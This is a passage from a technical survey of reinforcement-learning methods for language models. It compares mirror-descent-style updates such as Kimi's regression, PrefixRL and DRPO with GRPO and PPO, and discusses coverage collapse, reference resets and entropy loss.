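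This bound is on the number of updates and assumes that the learner knows the reward of every response. A learner that has to sample needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct answer. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts on which nearly all of 512 attempts fail. Usually every response in a batch gets a reward of 0, so the estimated gradient is zero and training stalls. The paper's method, PrefixRL, finds one correct response per prompt by repeated sampling and cuts it off at points from which the model succeeds reasonably often. It then trains the model both to complete these partial responses and to answer the original prompts.

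For a version of PrefixRL with mirror descent updates, the shortfall after T updates is provably at most of order √(log R/T) plus an error from estimating values, where R is the largest number of attempts needed to find a correct response. On a problem constructed with responses of H tokens, ordinary training fails unless the number of samples approaches e^H. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the best alternative with half the compute, including the compute spent on finding correct responses.

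### The update in the Kimi reports

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published an update of this kind in its 2025 reports on the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. Taking logarithms of Hedge's update gives

log(πₖ₊₁(y|x)/πₖ(y|x)) = η × (r(x,y) − b(x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and b(x) the normaliser, equal to 1/η times the logarithm of the average of exp(ηr) over responses from πₖ. Kimi's training algorithm fits a network to this equation by regression, in four steps.

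1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and compute their rewards.
2. Estimate b(x) for each prompt.
3. Take gradient steps on the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, averaged over the sampled responses.
4. Make the trained network the new reference policy πₖ and repeat.

The method needs no critic, and its loss contains the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself. Most implementations simplify step 2 by replacing b(x) with the mean reward of the sampled responses. The K1.5 report also describes a version that estimates the normaliser.

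Moonshot AI kept the approach for at least one more generation. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2.5 among the models trained with online policy mirror descent. Two 2026 training methods from outside the company, OAPL and KARL, use the same regression.

### What the mean reward changes

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows how far the mean is from the normaliser:

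b(x) = (mean reward) + (1/η) × KL(πₖ‖πₖ₊₁),

where πₖ₊₁ is the exact mirror descent target. When η is small, the target is close to the old policy and the two nearly agree. For a prompt that the model gets right 10% of the time, the mean reward is 0.1, and the normaliser is 0.105 at η = 0.1 but 0.885 at η = 20.

With the mean reward and η = 20, the regression asks the network to make each correct response e^18, or about 66 million, times as likely. That is impossible, because correct responses have a total probability of 0.1 and so can become at most ten times as likely. The network has to compromise. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out which compromise minimises the loss exactly. It is the policy that maximises

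expected reward − (1/η) × KL(π‖πₖ) − w × χ²(π‖πₖ).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/πₖ − 1)² over responses from the old policy, so it penalises large values of π/πₖ much more heavily than KL divergence does. Its weight w depends on the prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large η, w approaches p(1−p)/2, so the χ² penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished.

In the example with p = 0.1 and η = 20, one exact mirror descent update raises the success rate from 10% to almost exactly 100%, while the Kimi version raises it to about 90%. With the Kimi version, each wrong response keeps about 11% of its old probability, compared with about 0.005% at p = 0.5. The Kimi version therefore suppresses wrong responses less on prompts that the model rarely solves.

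The mean reward is also easier to estimate than the normaliser. Suppose the success rate p is 5%, η is 20, and the algorithm sets the target for each response using the other 15 responses to the same prompt. There is a 46% chance that none of those 15 is correct, in which case the estimated normaliser gives a wrong response a target log-ratio of 0, meaning no change. If exactly one of the 15 is correct, the target is −17, which would all but eliminate the response. The mean reward gives targets of 0 and −1.3 in these two cases. Xu and colleagues' error bounds imply that the estimated normaliser becomes reliable only once the number of samples exceeds about 1/p.

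### Results against GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, is a common alternative that resembles PPO but has no critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

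Xu and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. In each round, the model answered each of 512 prompts 16 times and was then trained on those responses for 16 gradient steps. An on-policy version of the policy gradient instead used a new, smaller batch for each gradient step. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, with 32 attempts per problem. The Kimi rows give the range over the values of η tested.

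| Method | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, a refinement of GRPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5 | not tested |
| Kimi update with mean reward | 17.6–19.6 | 42.6–44.0 |

The Kimi update clearly beat GRPO on both models, but it did not beat every strong alternative. On the larger model, it tied with GSPO, which clips one probability ratio for the whole response. On the smaller model, most of GRPO's deficit disappeared when the model trained on fresh responses, so reusing old ones probably caused most of the gap. The Kimi update roughly matched the on-policy gradient with 4.6 times less training time per token. Its lead of about one point is smaller than the spread between its own settings. On the 7B model, the middle value of η did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, which looks like noise of about two points.

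When Xu and colleagues estimated the normaliser instead of using the mean, training was very unstable and could collapse even with a much stronger KL penalty. Approximating mirror descent therefore worked better than trying to follow it exactly, as their analysis of sampling error predicts.

### How a good base model can lose its best response

REINFORCE is the ordinary policy gradient, estimated from sampled responses. The earlier results showed that this gradient is slow when the best action starts out rare. Huang and colleagues proved that it can also be slow when the best response starts out common, because training can make that response rare, which they call coverage collapse.

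Their example has one prompt and a table with a separate score for each response. The best response earns a reward of 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A decent response earns 1 − 3ε and starts with probability 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about 1/ε responses that earn nothing. This base model is good for the prompt, because drawing 26 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward would give the best response 99% of the time.

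As before, each score's gradient is the response's probability times its advantage. With ε = 0.01, the decent response earns 0.97 and the average reward starts at 0.49. The gradient is 0.085 for the best response and 0.16 for the decent one, whose score rises faster because it is twice as likely. This continues while the worthless responses keep the average reward low, and they fade slowly because each has a tiny probability and hence a tiny gradient. By the time they have faded, the decent response dominates and the best one is so rare that its gradient has almost vanished. The average reward rises throughout this phase. Hedge avoids the problem because each update multiplies the odds of the best response against the decent one by exp(3εη), however rare the best response is.

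The theorem covers exact gradients, any learning rate α up to 1/5, and any ε up to 1/64. If the policy is to get within ε of the best reward and stay there, the probability of the best response must first fall to roughly exp(−1/(4√ε)), and the number of gradient steps is at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε).

This holds with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. Without the penalty, the bound is larger, about exp(1/(16ε))/(158α). The table gives both bounds for α = 1/5.

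| Target shortfall ε | Steps with a KL penalty, at least | Steps without a penalty, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | more than 10²⁶⁹ |

The penalty cannot prevent the collapse because it has to be weak. With a fixed reference, the regularised optimum comes within ε of the best reward only if η is at least (log 4)/(3ε), which is 462 for ε = 0.001. If the best response then becomes 1,000 times rarer, the penalty raises its effective reward by only log(1000)/462, or about 0.015.

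The bounds become severe only at a level of precision that few training runs aim for. The example also depends on a response that is nearly as good as the best one. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt equals the probability of a best response, so the two rise and fall together. Coverage could still collapse on some prompts while the average reward over all prompts rises, because a network shares its parameters across prompts. Graded rewards, such as scores from a model trained on human preferences, come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

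### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the KL divergence from the latest policy instead of the base model. Each round of training fixes the current policy as the reference, uses a strong penalty with η around 1, and takes enough gradient steps to get close to the mirror descent target. The strong penalty keeps the best response from becoming rare within a round, and resetting the reference lets improvements accumulate across rounds.

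If the KL divergence from the new policy to its target is at most 1/(64CT² log(eT)) after each of T rounds, the final policy falls short of the best reward by at most log(2C)/(ηT). On at least 81% of prompts, every policy along the way keeps at least half the base model's probability of a best response. This guarantee covers the last iterate but requires extreme accuracy. With C = 100 and η = 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes 530 rounds, each with a KL error of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

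To bound the total cost, they assumed that the policy is a softmax over fixed features of the prompt and response, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained model. They also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, which ensures that the policy can represent every mirror descent target exactly. The table shows how the cost grows as the target shortfall ε shrinks, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the base model.

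| Method with resets | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Kimi update, mean reward | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| Kimi update, estimated normaliser | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Regression on pairs of responses, which cancels the normaliser | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

Using the mean reward biases the Kimi update. To keep the bias small, η has to shrink in proportion to √ε, so training takes more rounds. Xu and colleagues used η between 10 and 200 in their runs, far above what this guarantee allows. At such values the chi-squared penalty has a large effect, and the update no longer approximates mirror descent closely.

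Huang and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a PPO-like method that adds clipping to the KL penalty. In their analysis, clipping limits how much extreme probability ratios affect the estimates but doesn't replace the penalty. They match the clipping range to η. For rewards between −1 and 1, η = 1 permits ratios from 0.14 to 7.4, while PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would correspond to η of about 0.1. This comparison is loose because their ratios are for whole responses, while PPO clips each token separately. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

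Their experiment uses exact gradients on a single prompt with 102 possible responses. To make the collapse more visible than in the proof's example, they widened the gap between the two good responses to 0.2 and lowered the starting probability of the best one to 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed reference first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. This confirms the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

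As in MDPO, the KL penalty does not affect the first gradient step after a reset, so resets help only if each round has several steps. Huang and colleagues note that language model training commonly uses one to four gradient steps per round and often omits the penalty.

### Falling entropy

Mirror descent without an entropy bonus should make a language model's responses less varied. With rewards of 0 and 1, exact updates converge to the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses. If the base model had 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt and 10 of them were correct, the entropy would fall from 6.9 to 2.3 nats. A fall in entropy during training is therefore not by itself a sign of failure.

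Loss of variety becomes a problem when it extends to the model's correct responses. Exact mirror descent keeps their relative probabilities unchanged because it multiplies them all by the same factor, but the ordinary gradient does not. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and the rest of the model's responses are wrong. Mirror descent keeps the ratio at 4 to 1, but one gradient step on a table of scores, with a learning rate of 1, raises it to about 4.6 to 1. The ratio keeps growing with further steps, though both responses earn the same reward.

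Setlur and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in a model trained first to imitate correct responses they had collected for hard problems, and then with reinforcement learning. The imitation step raised the chance that a single attempt was correct, but entropy quickly collapsed. After about 100 reinforcement learning updates, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct had fallen. Extra attempts help only if they differ, so this measure can detect a loss of variety that does not show up in single-attempt accuracy.

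Not every mirror descent method shows this drawback. On the 7B model, Xu and colleagues' Kimi-style update beat GRPO on single attempts, on solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, and on majority voting over those 32 attempts. The comparison is with GRPO rather than the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed.

### Which divergence to penalise

All the theory above treats a response as one action, but a language model generates one token at a time, and most training code limits the change in each token's probability. PPO and GRPO do this using the ratio of new to old probability. Yao and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor measure of change when the vocabulary is large. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, although the policy has barely changed. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, inside PPO's usual range,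 although the model generates a different token a fifth of the time.

DRPO penalises the squared change in the sampled token's probability, weighted by the size of the advantage. Without the advantage weights, this penalty summed over the vocabulary would be the squared Euclidean distance between the old and new policies, which is the main alternative to KL divergence in the exact theory. The weights mean that the penalty is not a distance in the mirror descent sense. The gradient for each token shrinks as its probability moves away from the old value and reverses once the change passes a set limit.

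The DRPO experiments covered six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and several levels of numerical precision. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the alternatives in all six. GRPO and SPO, which penalises the squared change in the ratio, often collapsed at low precision. Training with no limit on policy change did well in some settings, but accuracy dropped during training in three of them, in one case from 25% to 17%. Some limit therefore seems necessary for reliable training, but ordinary KL penalties on each token and DRPO without the advantage weights both did worse than full DRPO.

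SPO's penalty is an advantage-weighted form of the chi-squared divergence, the same divergence that Xu and colleagues credit for the stability of the Kimi update. The two findings are compatible because the algorithms apply the penalty differently. In SPO, the weight on a token's gradient changes in proportion to the ratio, so one rare token whose probability rises a hundredfold can dominate a batch. The Kimi loss contains the logarithm of the ratio, which is 4.6 in that case, and the chi-squared penalty appears only in the solution that the regression approaches. This supports Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient a penalty produces on sampled data matters more than which divergence the penalty uses.

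Another disagreement is over which policy to measure the change from. In large systems, many machines generate responses with older copies of the model while training continues. Zhang proposes measuring KL divergence from the copy that generated each response. The reference then moves with the data, much as it does with resets. For each token, Zhang replaces the normaliser with a KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, so the method needs only one response per prompt.

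In *Towards Better Training Signal*, Huang, Liu and Chen (2026) limit the product of the ratio and the advantage instead of the ratio alone, and relate this to mirror descent with clipped gradients. Their method's best scores in training were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than GRPO's best scores. These gains are smaller than the differences between settings of η in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

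### What reports from large runs can establish

Kimi K2's training shows that a regression derived from mirror descent, with a reference policy that is updated every round, can work at the scale of a leading open model. The model's ability also depends on the base model, the training problems, the rewards and the optimiser (Muon, whereas most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent), so the result doesn't establish that mirror descent is the reason for it.

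Huang and colleagues report that developers of leading open models disagree about which objective to optimise. DeepSeek's procedures combine clipping with a KL penalty and reset the reference periodically, while other developers leave out the penalty. If procedures that differ in these ways all produce strong models, the success of any one is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, reports that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can come to dominate the loss and slow learning, and it resets the reference to fix this. This supports one half of the argument for resets, that a strong penalty towards a fixed policy prevents further improvement. It doesn't bear on coverage collapse, which occurs when the penalty is weak. Testing for coverage collapse would require tracking the probability of the best responses to individual prompts,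 in runs that differ only in how often they reset the reference.
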